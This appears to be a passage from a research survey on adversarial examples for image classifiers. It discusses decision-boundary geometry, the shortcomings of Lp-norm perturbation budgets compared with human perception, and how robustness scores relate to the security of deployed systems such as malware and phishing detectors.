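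Mickisch and colleagues tracked the average distance from images to the decision boundary during training on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. The distance was very small before training, jumped during the first epoch, then fell and never returned to its early peak. The fall was steepest at first but continued late in training, when accuracy was barely improving. They report the same trend for CIFAR-10.

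The distances to the boundary fell while test accuracy was still rising, so whatever brought the boundary closer was also helping the network label new images correctly. The distances were also about the same for training and test images. Both findings count against overfitting, in which a network fits details of its training images that don't carry over to new ones.

When PGD examples replaced half of each training batch, distances to the decision boundary stayed much higher than in ordinary training. On Fashion-MNIST they fell only slightly after the first epoch, and on MNIST they rose. The average L2 distance on MNIST was nearly twice that of the ordinary network, although the training had used L-infinity perturbations.

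Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones under both kinds of training, because the training loss penalises mistakes, so each update tends to pull the boundary towards the misclassified images. When the boundary passes one of them, that image becomes correctly classified but is still very close to the boundary. Mickisch and colleagues found that this accounts for only part of the overall fall in distance, because the boundary also got closer to the other correctly classified images.

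DeepFool gives upper bounds on the distance to the decision boundary, so the curves could fall partly because the attack works better on a more fully trained network. Mickisch and colleagues suggest checking this with other attacks or with certified lower bounds.

### Flatter boundaries with more pieces

Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones (2022), in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*, conclude that robust networks have more complex boundaries than ordinary ones. They define complexity as the number of flat pieces in the boundary. This number can rise while curvature falls, so their conclusion is compatible with the finding that adversarial training makes boundaries flatter. For example, a wide arc built from 100 straight pieces can make the same 90-degree turn as a two-piece right-angled corner, but in bends of less than one degree each.

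They didn't count the pieces of any network's boundary. Instead they asked when robustness would force a boundary to have more of them:

1. Take a training image and its d nearest neighbours from another class, where d is the number of input dimensions. One flat boundary can separate the image from all these neighbours.
2. Find the blend of the neighbours that is closest to the image, where a blend is a weighted average.
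3. Suppose that an attacker moves the image to this blend. If the blend should keep the image's original label, one flat boundary is no longer enough, because the blend lies among the neighbours.

The shortest such move in CIFAR-10 has an L2 length of 0.578, and this argument doesn't show that robustness to perturbations below that threshold requires any extra pieces. The usual L2 budget and the perturbation size that Paiton and colleagues used for training are both 0.5, which is below the threshold. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 8/255 can exceed it by changing about 340 of the 3,072 coordinates.

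Kienitz and colleagues compared 13 robust networks with ordinarily trained copies of the same architectures, using 132 blends that were unusually close to their original images. In four pairs for which they give details, the robust networks kept the original image's label on 79% to 94% of the blends, compared with 50% to 62% for the ordinary ones. The researchers infer that the robust networks had wrapped extra pieces around the blends.

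This inference is fairly weak. Robust networks are trained to keep an image's label over a larger distance, so we would expect them to keep it on nearby blends too. Kienitz and colleagues acknowledge that they also assume a more complex boundary around one image means a more complex boundary overall. Many of the blends are blurs with no recognisable object, so it isn't clear that keeping the label is correct.

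The two results could both hold for the same network, because one concerns how much a boundary bends at points close to images and the other concerns how many pieces it needs to go around them. Testing this would require measuring curvature and counting pieces on the same boundary.

### Pockets and linearity as explanations

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples occupy small pockets that lie close to almost every image but are very unlikely to turn up by chance. Measurements contradict the idea that these pockets are isolated. If they were, few perpendicular directions from an image would reach one, and a slightly longer perturbation would often come out on the other side. Instead, the boundary was close in at least 50 perpendicular directions, and He and colleagues' longer perturbations reached a region that withstood noise. Fifty directions give an attacker many options,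 but random noise still rarely finds such a region, as Szegedy and colleagues suggested, because those directions are a small part of a space with 3,072 dimensions.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to small perturbations because they are too linear. This predicts that the boundary near an image is roughly flat and that random noise must be about √d times longer than the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary, where d is the number of input dimensions. Both predictions hold fairly well in most directions. But flatness itself does not explain the vulnerability, because adversarial training makes boundaries both flatter and more distant. Universal perturbations also depend on the directions in which the boundary is curved. The steepness of the score is the part of the explanation that remains. A flat boundary is close when the logit gap is small compared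 with its gradient, and adversarial training can change that ratio without making the boundary more curved.

### Tilted boundaries and high dimensions

Tanay and Griffin (2016) proposed that the images lie near a surface of much lower dimension than the input space. A boundary can separate the classes correctly on this surface and still tilt until it is nearly parallel to the surface and very close to the images. An example is the classifier in Fawzi and colleagues' toy problem that relies on an invisible shift in brightness.

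The explanation predicts that the shortest perturbations point in directions in which real images hardly vary. None of these studies compared the two sets of directions, so this main prediction remains untested by them. Two other results count against simple versions of the explanation. Tilting a flat boundary would not produce 50 directions in which the boundary is close, and Tanay and Griffin linked strong tilting to overfitting, which doesn't match the fall in distance that Mickisch and colleagues observed.

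Other researchers have argued that high dimension makes adversarial examples unavoidable. Shafahi and colleagues proved in 2018 that, if the images of a class are spread widely enough through the input space, any classifier that makes some errors must make one close to most of those images. This limits how far the boundary can be from most images. But two networks with the same input space and the same data had median distances that differed by a factor of several, so dimension can't be what keeps the boundary as close as 0.1. Adversarial training may still reach the limit eventually.

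Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) related the distance to the nearest decision boundary to the error rate under Gaussian noise. If adding noise with standard deviation σ to an input causes errors with probability μ, a flat boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(1 − μ) from that input, the same formula as in randomised smoothing. For example, an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.1 implies a distance of 0.23. Improving robustness to noise should therefore also move the nearest boundary farther away, and vice versa.

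He and colleagues' results support this on CIFAR-10, where adversarial training increased the distance to the boundary both along random directions and along the shortest path found. On MNIST, adversarial training brought the boundary closer along random directions, but the average perturbation from the minimum-norm attack grew from 0.073 to 0.088 (root mean square per pixel). So the formula is a useful approximation, but training can change the boundary's shape enough that the two distances no longer change together.

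### Predictive features that small changes can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that adversarial examples exploit real patterns in the data. According to Kienitz and colleagues' summary, common image datasets contain features that predict the label very well but are brittle. Training only for accuracy favors these features, and an attacker can reverse them with a small change to the image.

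If this explanation is right, the boundary should move closer to the data as test accuracy improves, because the network is learning patterns that are useful but easy to reverse. Mickisch and colleagues observed this. Different images and different networks should also share weak directions, as the work on universal perturbations found, since networks trained on the same data can learn the same patterns. Training that penalises brittle features should leave perturbations that look more like the new class, such as the boats with wheels.

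Of the five explanations, this one fits the measurements best, but they can't establish it, because distances and curvatures don't show whether the pattern in a perturbation predicts anything about real images. Ilyas and colleagues tested that separately. They perturbed images until a network gave each one a new label, then trained a second network on the perturbed images with the new labels, which looked wrong to a person. The second network still labelled unaltered test images far better than chance, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also occur in real images of the new class.

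## Why a small norm does not mean an unchanged meaning

Norm-based tests assume that a perturbation with a small norm leaves the correct label unchanged. But such a perturbation can alter an image's meaning, in which case the test rewards a network for keeping a label that has become wrong. The tests also leave out changes that preserve the meaning but have a large norm.

### A one-pixel shift with the largest possible norm

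A CIFAR-sized image has alternating black and white vertical stripes, each one pixel wide. If the pattern shifts one pixel to the right, with the last column wrapping around to the left edge, a person still sees the same stripes. But every pixel has switched between black and white, so all 3,072 coordinates have changed by 1, and the change has an L2 norm of √3,072, or about 55. Brightening every coordinate of a grey image by 8/255 produces a change with an L2 norm of only 1.74.

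Suppose a CIFAR-sized image consists of alternating black and white stripes, each one pixel wide. Shifting the stripes by one pixel turns every black pixel white and every white pixel black, and no valid change to the image is larger in L0, L1, L2 or L-infinity. Shifting them by one more pixel restores the original image, so the distance returns to zero.

Photographs are less extreme, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, describe two slightly rotated or shifted photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. A network mistook the dog in one for a cat and the horse in the other for a truck. Both changes had an L2 norm of at least 15.83, more than 30 times the usual limit of 0.5, and changed at least one coordinate by 0.87 or more.

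### Attacks that only rotate and shift

These photographs came from *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), in which Engstrom, Tran and colleagues tested such changes systematically. Their attacker may rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it along each axis by up to about 10% of its size, or 3 pixels for CIFAR-10. The attacker chooses only three numbers, one angle and two shifts, compared with 3,072 in a pixel attack. They tried all 775 combinations of 31 angles and five shifts along each axis, and counted an image as a failure if any combination changed the label to a wrong one.

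| Dataset | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under the worst rotation and shift |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99% | 26% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93% | 3% |
| ImageNet | 76% | 31% |

Even a single random rotation and shift could reduce accuracy by up to 30%, whereas random pixel noise within the usual budgets rarely does much harm. Trying ten random combinations and keeping the worst is already an effective attack, so an attacker needs no gradients. Gradients are a poor guide here because the loss has many separate peaks as the angle and shift vary, and a gradient search tends to stop at a low one. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs from different starting points agree closely, but this does not hold for rotations.

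Training against L-infinity perturbations did not make networks robust to rotations and shifts, and combining the two kinds of attack lowered accuracy more than either did alone. Training on randomly rotated and shifted images helped a lot on MNIST but only a little on the other datasets. Engstrom and colleagues did better by training on the worst of ten random transformations of each image and taking a majority vote over several transformed copies at test time. On ImageNet, this raised accuracy under the grid attack to 56%, compared with 34% with training on random transformations.

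Unlike a pixel change of 8/255, a 30-degree rotation is easy to see, but a person would normally give the image the same label after either attack.

### What people notice

In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked whether any Lp norm matches what people can see. They showed participants 299-by-299-pixel photographs of a panda, a macaw and a cat. Participants pressed an arrow key to gradually strengthen a perturbation until the image looked just noticeably different from the original. Each photograph had ten perturbations, including two from FGSM and PGD attacks. Of the 68 people who enrolled, 42 passed all four attention checks.

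If people judged changes by some Lp norm, every just-noticeable change to one photograph would have the same length in that norm. For the panda photograph, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the median L1 length of a just-noticeable change was about 1,070,000 for the FGSM perturbation and 8,900 for a change to 96 scattered pixels, a factor of 120.

An Lp norm doesn't depend on where in an image the changes are, so no choice of p can account for the effect of location on whether people notice them. Two of the perturbations to the cat photograph each changed the red value of 288 pixels, all by the same amount a. Both have an Lp norm of a × 288^(1/p), so when a is equal, their norms are equal for every p. But participants noticed the change at a median a of 37 when the pixels were around the cat's eyes and 62 when they were scattered at random.

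Of the measures the study compared, the L3 norm varied least between just-noticeable images, but it still varied a lot. The study covers only three photographs, and participants could go back to the original at any time, which a person checking a real system's inputs often can't do.

People can also notice a change to an image without changing their minds about what it shows. Sharif and colleagues tested whether alterations affect what people think an image shows by asking 399 participants to each choose one of ten labels for 25 images. One group saw unaltered images, a second saw images altered to fool an adversarially trained network, and a third saw images altered to mislead people as well, under similar limits on the norm.

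| Images and limit | Participants | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, altered to fool the network | Accuracy, altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0, about 5% of pixels on average | 201 | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 length of 6 | 99 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity of 0.1 | 99 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The MNIST result is the clearest. A member of the team edited the digits by hand, changing about 35 of the 784 pixels on average, and participants were confident in their wrong answers (4.19 on a scale of 1 to 5). On CIFAR-10 their confidence fell to about 3, so they may have made some of the errors only because the pictures had become hard to read.

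The CIFAR-10 limits were also large. The L2 limit of 6 is 12 times the budget that later became standard, and the L∞ limit of 0.1 is about three times the standard 8/255. The experiment shows that a norm limit can allow changes of meaning, but it does not show whether the standard budgets allow them.

### Changing the correct label inside the ball

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) attacks robust networks with small perturbations that change an input's meaning. In the resulting "invariance adversarial examples", the correct label changes but the network still outputs the original one.

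They built these examples for MNIST without using any network:

1. Take a digit, such as an 8, and the images in the dataset that show other digits.
2. Rotate and shift those images slightly, and pick the one that is now closest to the 8 in the chosen norm.
3. Move the 8 towards this image within the budget. For L0, split the difference into clusters of pixels and apply only the clusters needed to make the new digit appear.

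One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the norm limit. Forty people then labelled a mix of altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the raters agreed on a label other than the original. All the raters gave the same answer on 98 of 100 unaltered digits.

| Change to the digit | Success rate, automatic | Success rate, by hand |
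|---|---|---|
| L0, about 26 pixels | 55% | – |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Mądry and colleagues used the 0.3 budget for their MNIST network. On the successful automatic examples at 0.3, that network's predictions never matched the new human labels, while an undefended network's matched 33% of the time. On the L0 examples, the undefended network's predictions matched the human labels 80% of the time, while those of the networks most robust to L0 changes matched 27% to 47% of the time.

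A certificate does not prevent this error. Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an L-infinity radius of 0.4. On their 100 automatically generated examples at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human label only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it matched the human label 12% of the time. The proof behind the certificate is correct, but at a radius of 0.4 many digits do not meet Mangal and colleagues' condition that the true label stay the same within ε.

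### Why more robustness can mean more errors of this kind

Let ε* be the length of the smallest change that gives an image a different correct label. If a network assigns the same label to every image within distance ε of the original, and ε is larger than ε*, it must be wrong about at least one of those images. If ε is smaller than ε*, the network may still fail on harmless changes longer than ε, such as rotations. A single radius could avoid both errors only if every harmless change were shorter than every change that alters the correct label.

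Shifting the stripes in the striped image produces an image as far from the original as any valid image can be. A ball around the original that includes the shifted image therefore includes every valid image, and a network robust over that ball would have to classify every image as "stripes".

Tramèr and colleagues state a lemma about the difficulty of replacing the Lp norm with a better distance. A distance is aligned if every image with the same correct label as x is closer to x than every image with a different label. With such a distance, one could label a new image by comparing it with one example of each class and choosing the label of the nearest. Constructing an aligned distance is therefore as hard as constructing a perfect classifier.

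This argument predicts harm only when ε is larger than ε*, but harm appeared in the experiments at smaller values. Tramèr and colleagues trained MNIST networks with L-infinity budgets from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often on the invariance examples, and even those trained with budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended network. A network trained at 0.2 was more likely than an undefended one to keep the original label on invariance examples with perturbations of 0.3 and 0.4, even though robustness to ordinary attacks usually stops near the training budget.

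Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal this problem, because MNIST contains only tidy, centred digits that are almost entirely black and white. For instance, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps predict whether an MNIST image shows an 8. Shifting every pixel by 0.4 hardly affects this count, since black stays below 0.5 and white stays above it. A network can therefore rely on the count and be accurate and robust on the test set. But a grey stroke of brightness 0.4, which a person would see clearly, does not change the count. Adding small rotations and shifts to adversarial training made such shortcuts harder to use and made networks agree with human labels more often, but networks trained this way against large perturbations still agreed less often than the undefended network did.

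The comparison with undefended networks counts only images whose correct label has changed, so a network that tends to keep its original prediction is bound to do badly. On ordinary adversarial examples, the undefended network does far worse. There were also few successful invariance examples, about 20 for L-infinity at 0.3. The results show that a high robustness score can hide a second kind of error, but they don't show that adversarial training makes networks worse overall.

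### How high a CIFAR-10 score should go

A budget of 0.3 on MNIST is unusually large. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, looked for the same problem on CIFAR-10 at the standard L-infinity budget of 8/255. They trained a network that reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack, 3 points above the best result at the time, and showed people a sample of the attacked images it misclassified. From this small study, they estimate that people would match the original labels on about 90% of attacked images. They attribute the remaining 10% to images that no longer fit their label, such as a picture labeled "horse" that people no longer saw as one.

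They also asked how far larger networks and more data could raise the score. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted the formula

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training images. As N and D grow, the first two terms vanish and the loss approaches E. B and E also depend on the quality of the synthetic images. With perfect images, the limit corresponds to an accuracy of about 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly a billion times as many as their best network needed.

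If the estimate of 90% is right, a network that always agreed with people would score about 90% on this test, not 100%. The leading score of 75.28% would then be about 15 points below human performance instead of 25. A network that scored 97% would have to keep the original label on many images that people had relabelled, so some of the answers that put it above 90% would be errors.

But a network can score above 90%. The certified MNIST network kept its score of 87% at a radius where people relabelled most of the hand-altered digits, which shows that a network can exceed the human level by keeping the original label when the meaning has changed. This makes the match between the two estimates of 90% less significant than Bartoldson and colleagues suggest. They need not agree, because one comes from human labels and the other from extrapolating a curve over nine orders of magnitude of computation.

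The human figure also depends on which network the attack targets. Bartoldson and colleagues cite Gaziv and colleagues, who found that adversarial images fool people more easily when they come from a robust network. AutoAttack against an ordinary network would probably have changed far fewer human labels. But AutoAttack searches for images that fool the network, not people, so it could have missed perturbations that change an image's meaning. The share of CIFAR-10 images that a perturbation within 8/255 could make people label differently may be higher than 10%.

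Human error also complicates the estimate. In the study by Sharif and colleagues, participants mislabelled an average of 7% to 9% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, although a majority vote would remove some of those mistakes.

### When ε is too large

One way to check a budget ε is to measure the distance between images of different classes. If a test image is within ε of an image with another label, no classifier can label both correctly and be robust at ε. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, searched MNIST for the closest pairs of different digits, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s.

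| Pair | L0 | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 and a 7, the closest in L0 | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| A 7 and a 9, the closest in L1 | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |

Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 usually leaves a digit readable, but the change has an L1 length of 235 and an L2 length of 8.4. In both norms, the noisy copy is further from the original than this 7 is from this 9. The L-infinity distances are in the right order, at 0.3 for the noise and almost 1 for the two digits. Goodfellow therefore found L-infinity better than the other norms in this example, though he noted that L0 and L1 can do better in different ones.

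Distances between dataset images can prove that a budget is too large but not that it is small enough, because someone can alter a digit's meaning without turning it into another image in the dataset. These pairs of dataset images are almost 1 apart in L-infinity, but changes of 0.4 made by hand were enough to change the labels of 88% of the altered digits. For the same reason, the L2 threshold of 0.578 that Kienitz and colleagues derived for CIFAR-10 from blends of dataset images doesn't show that shorter perturbations are harmless.

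There is fairly strong evidence that larger perturbation budgets on CIFAR-10 allow changes to an image's meaning. Tramèr and colleagues name two defences that aimed at an L-infinity budget of 32/255, although earlier work had shown that perturbations of this size can turn one class into another. Sharif and colleagues misled most of their participants with a smaller budget of 0.1, or about 25/255.

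On ImageNet, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change with an L2 norm of 19, while random noise with the same norm was invisible. This shows that changes of equal norm can affect an image's meaning differently, but it isn't evidence against the much smaller L2 budget of 3 that researchers commonly use. With that budget, an attacker can change only 12 colour pixels by 0.5 in every channel, too few to replace most objects. A budget can still be too large for an image whose subject is only a few pixels wide. Sharif and colleagues consider setting a separate limit for each image, which would need either a reliable automatic method or a person to check every image.

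### Structural, transport and learned distances

The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images, and gives 1 for identical ones. Sharif and colleagues found that it can be high for images with different content and low for images with the same content. Photographs of two different animals had an SSIM of 0.89, while one of those photographs and a noisy copy of it had an SSIM of only 0.77. An image of a horse and a slightly transformed version of it had an SSIM of 0.36.

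A Wasserstein distance, also called the earth mover's distance, measures the least work needed to rearrange one image's brightness into the other's. If work means brightness multiplied by the distance it moves, the shifted stripes are very close to the original, because each white column moves by only one pixel. This measure handles small shifts well, but the distance can also be small when a small object is erased, since its brightness need only spread to nearby pixels. Sen and colleagues tested a version that treats the images as histograms, and it didn't match what people noticed either. By this measure, a uniform change to the whole cat photograph had to be far larger than a change to a small rectangle before participants noticed it.

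Learned distances such as LPIPS pass two images through a trained neural network and compare its internal activations, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. DISTS is a related measure that is more tolerant of differences in texture. In 2026, Shirian and colleagues used both to compare L1 attacks on ImageNet with and without a cap on the change to each coordinate. At some caps, the capped attacks gave lower distances on both measures, including on images where both attacks succeeded. They claim only a lower measured distance, since they didn't ask people whether the change was harder to see.

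The main objection to learned distances is that an attacker can fool the network that computes them. If the LPIPS distance must stay below ε, the attacker can use the same gradient methods as in any other attack to search for an image that people would label differently but whose activations barely change. Tramèr and colleagues cite two earlier papers which found that ordinary networks often produce nearly identical internal features for images with different meanings.

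Conversely, a change that people barely notice can move a network's features a long way. Sen and colleagues measured distance in the last hidden layer of an ImageNet network. For the macaw, the median distance of a just-noticeable change was 1.8 for scattered red pixels and 13.6, more than seven times as large, for a PGD attack on that same network.

A distance computed from an adversarially trained network may be safer. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which it was hard to find images that differ in meaning but produce similar outputs in such networks. But by the lemma about aligned distances, a distance that never failed would amount to a perfect classifier, so a test based on a learned distance partly measures how well the tested network agrees with the network that defines the distance.

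### Testing many kinds of change

Researchers can test a network on many kinds of change instead of looking for one correct distance. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) argues for this on the grounds that no single, simply defined perturbation is likely to cover what a deployed network will encounter.

In 2025, *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* tested a range of image networks with six kinds of attack: random perturbations, two types of geometric mask, altered objects, common image corruptions, and changes of artistic style. Multiplying the amount of training data by ten lowered the success rate of these attacks by about 3.2% on average, and multiplying network size by ten lowered it by about 13.4%. Some networks trained on carefully selected images did better than others trained on far more images. Adversarial fine-tuning of one architecture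 helped with changes of structure but not of colour, and people still outperformed the networks.

A suite of this kind reveals failures that an Lp score does not, but it has no common scale for measuring changes as different as a mask and a change of style. It therefore can't give a boundary distance or a certificate covering everything in between. The result also depends on which changes the designers thought of, and most of these tests apply a fixed change without searching for the worst one.

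Sharif and colleagues point out that combining several distances in one rule doesn't solve the problem either. If a changed image has to be close in both L2 and L-infinity, the rule still excludes harmless rotations. If being close in either norm is enough, the rule allows every change of meaning that either norm allows on its own.

Mangal and colleagues accept that nobody can define similarity of meaning formally, and defend Lp robustness as a minimum requirement. A network that changes its answer when every pixel changes by an invisible amount has a fault, however it handles rotated images. This is a good reply to the complaint that Lp balls leave out too much, but it answers the complaint that they include too much only if ε is small enough that the correct label stays the same. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an ε of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 meets that condition for roughly nine in ten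 attacked images. On MNIST with an ε of 0.4, keeping the same label throughout the ball is often a mistake, so it can't be a minimum requirement.

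## What a norm-based score shows about the security of a deployed system

Public rankings measure robust accuracy under fixed rules. The attacker knows the whole network and can change every pixel within the budget ε, but can't swap a difficult image for an easier one. People who attack deployed systems work under different limits, so the score may be a poor predictor of their success.

### What an attacker has to preserve

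In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) sorted attackers by which inputs they are free to submit.

| Class of attack | Who chooses the starting point | What the attacker must preserve | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Somebody else | The exact appearance, so that a person can't tell the two inputs apart | None found |
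| Content-preserving perturbation | Somebody else | The content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker | The look or sound of a genuine input | Passing a face-recognition camera while guards watch |
| Content-constrained input | The attacker | A message or a function | Spam and malware |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker | Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises faces |

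In the boxing example, the people watching the stream want the attacker to succeed. They will tolerate a cropped picture or a recording of a television screen, and pirates use such tricks. These changes have very large norms. A spammer doesn't start from an existing image, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

Norm-based tests most closely match attacks limited to indistinguishable perturbations, which are changes people can't notice. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would be limited in this way and found no compelling case. Attackers may prefer a subtle change because it could go unnoticed for longer or be easier to deny, but if subtlety fails, most of them can make a visible change or start from a different input.

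They also examined the scenarios that papers on defences use as motivation. The most common is a slightly altered stop sign that a self-driving car misreads. An attacker who wants a crash can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every car. Designers have to plan for missing signs anyway, since wind also blows them down. Carlini and colleagues add that few people would profit from making self-driving cars misread signs.

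In a second scenario, a driver alters a number plate so that a traffic camera misreads it. A person could then review the photograph, so the driver would do better to obscure the plate from both people and machines. In a third, someone alters a cheque to fool the machine that reads the amount, but the bank can reverse the payment once a clerk compares the image with the transaction.

Gilmer and colleagues call their examples sketches. In 2018 they found no case where an attacker needed to make an invisible change, but someone could still find one. A few exceptions wouldn't defeat their argument, which requires only that most attackers have easier options.

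### From Lp robustness to security

Even if a network withstands every perturbation in an Lp ball, an attacker can still use changes outside that ball. Gilmer and colleagues tested this on the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which had held up well against L-infinity attacks of size 0.3. They changed only background pixels, defined as those more than two steps from any bright pixel, but allowed changes of any size. The network's accuracy fell to 0%, although the digits were still easy to read. In another test, they drew a line at a random angle across the image, which required no knowledge of the network. The network made an error after a median of six attempts.

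A larger ε would not solve the problem, because a ball big enough to contain these background changes would also contain images of other digits.

An attacker may not need to perturb the input. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits unaltered inputs until the network misclassifies one. Adversarial training often makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on unaltered inputs. The leading robust CIFAR-10 network under L-infinity mislabels 6.4% of unaltered test images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary network. An attacker who picks images at random needs 11 attempts for a better than even chance of an error from the robust network, and 139 for the ordinary one.

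Gilmer and colleagues conclude that anything that increases test error should count as making a system less secure. One of them, Goodfellow, disagrees in the same paper, arguing that for security the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other networks. The one-step attack FGSM picks a single point near each image, a vanishingly small part of the input space, yet that point fools most undefended networks. His objection is convincing when the attacker must get one particular image past the system, but if any image will do, ordinary errors are as useful to the attacker as adversarial ones.

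Some attacks don't involve altered inputs. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy of attacks from the US standards agency NIST, published in March 2025, lists data poisoning, privacy breaches and abuse among its keywords, alongside evasion. Data poisoning means corrupting the examples from which a network learns, while adversarial examples are used for evasion. The taxonomy also distinguishes types of system, stages of the life cycle and the attacker's capabilities, according to TrustThink's summary, *NIST AI 100-2 E2025* (2025). A norm-based score covers one form of evasion, against a finished classifier, so a network with an excellent score could still have learned from poisoned data.

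Lp robustness does not generally imply security, as Carlini and colleagues, several of whom have built or broken Lp defences, acknowledge. The inference holds only for an attacker who must stay inside the Lp ball and can gain nothing in any other way.

### From a lack of Lp robustness to insecurity

A failure under a norm-based test seems to show more about a deployed system's security than a success does. Carlini and colleagues write that a network which fails against Lp-bounded perturbations will "almost certainly" also fail under more realistic threat models, because real attackers usually have more freedom than the norm bound allows. If a network fails when the attacker can change each pixel by at most 8/255, it should also fail when the attacker can do that and more.

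A norm-based score is informative about a deployed system's security if the attacker can make the perturbations in the norm ball. Carlini and colleagues point out that researchers usually assume, often without saying so, that the attacker can set the network's inputs directly. Someone who alters a road sign can't do that, because the network receives a camera's image of the sign. Suppose the attacker alters the sign to raise and lower alternate pixels by 8/255. If the camera's view shifts by half a pixel, each recorded pixel is the average of a raised and a lowered one, and the perturbation disappears.

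In slides on attacking road-sign recognition, Hammel shows a perturbed image of a stop sign. A network classifies the raw file as a 50 speed-limit sign, but doesn't make this error on a smartphone photograph of the image. He says camera noise, angle, lighting and background spoil such attacks, and concludes that the attacks need input that is correct to the last bit and access to the network's parameters. Larger stickers survive these disturbances better.

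Physical attacks work when they use larger changes. Mangal and colleagues list patterned eyeglasses and T-shirts that fool face recognition, and patches that make a vehicle's network classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign. Gilmer and colleagues describe one well-known set of altered stop signs as far from subtle. L0 is the only norm in which such patches might be small, since they cover only part of the sign.

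These results give little support to Carlini and colleagues' inference. The networks concerned were fragile in both ways, but almost every ordinarily trained network does badly in Lp tests, so the two weaknesses would occur together even if they were unrelated. A better test would apply the same stickers to a robust network and an ordinary one with the same architecture.

Ad-blocking is closer to the conditions of an Lp test. Some ad-blockers recognise advertisements by their appearance, and Mangal and colleagues cite work in which web content caused such an ad-blocker to classify an advertisement as neutral content. A website's owner can set the pixels of an image exactly, with no camera in between. So can anyone who uploads a picture, unless the site resizes or compresses it first.

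### Inputs that still have to function

Many malware and phishing detectors classify features computed from a file or page, and an attacker can change those features only by changing the file or page itself. *SpacePhish* (2022), a study of phishing detectors, calls these two levels the feature space and the problem space, and warns that a perturbation computed on features may not correspond to any real page. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study on Windows malware, likewise accepts gradient attacks on features only if the attacker can then build a file with the altered features.

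Network intrusion detection shows why this is an obstacle. A detector might describe a connection by its number of packets (10), its total size (5,000 bytes) and its average packet size (500 bytes). An Lp attack could lower the average to 480 and leave the other two numbers unchanged, but no connection can have those three values. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) describes the features of intrusion detectors as highly correlated and constrained, and says that outsiders cannot see such a detector's gradients or freely query it.

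*SpacePhish Description and Resources*, the phishing study's website, reports that easy changes to a page, made with almost no knowledge of the detector, caused small but statistically significant drops in performance. Changes made directly to the features lowered performance more, but an attacker would first have to break into the detector to make them. A score based on feature changes would therefore overstate how vulnerable these detectors were to an outsider. Still, the easy changes sometimes cut the confidence of detectors built for a competition by more than half.

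The best evidence for Carlini and colleagues' inference comes from Gmail, which uses a neural network called Magika to identify an attachment's file type and send it to a suitable malware scanner. In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) fooled Magika in 90% of cases by changing 13 bytes of a malicious file. The file then went to a scanner meant for another type, which was less likely to detect the malware. A published version of Magika reads 1,536 bytes of each file, so 13 bytes are less than 1% of its input.

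An L0 distance of 13 was a correct warning here because the attacker controls the bytes of the file. But real attackers aren't limited to changing that few bytes. Nasr and colleagues point out that malware authors already produce endless variants of the same program, and that no person inspects the file for changes. The program only has to keep working. Changing 1,000 bytes in a hidden comment is no more suspicious than changing ten. The researchers report the number of changed bytes because it shows how easy the attack is and helps them compare defences.

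The researchers could also prepare the attack on their own copy of the network, because Google had published Magika and Gmail was then using exactly the same parameters. If Google had kept the parameters private, an attacker would have had to query Gmail or hope that an attack on a similar network would also work on Gmail's.

"Almost certainly" is therefore too strong for systems that take input from a camera or use computed features. The inference is good for files, uploaded images and web pages that a network reads directly, provided the attacker can obtain the network or a close enough substitute.

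### What attackers have been seen to do

A network can be vulnerable to an attack that no one has used against it. For *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of failures, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

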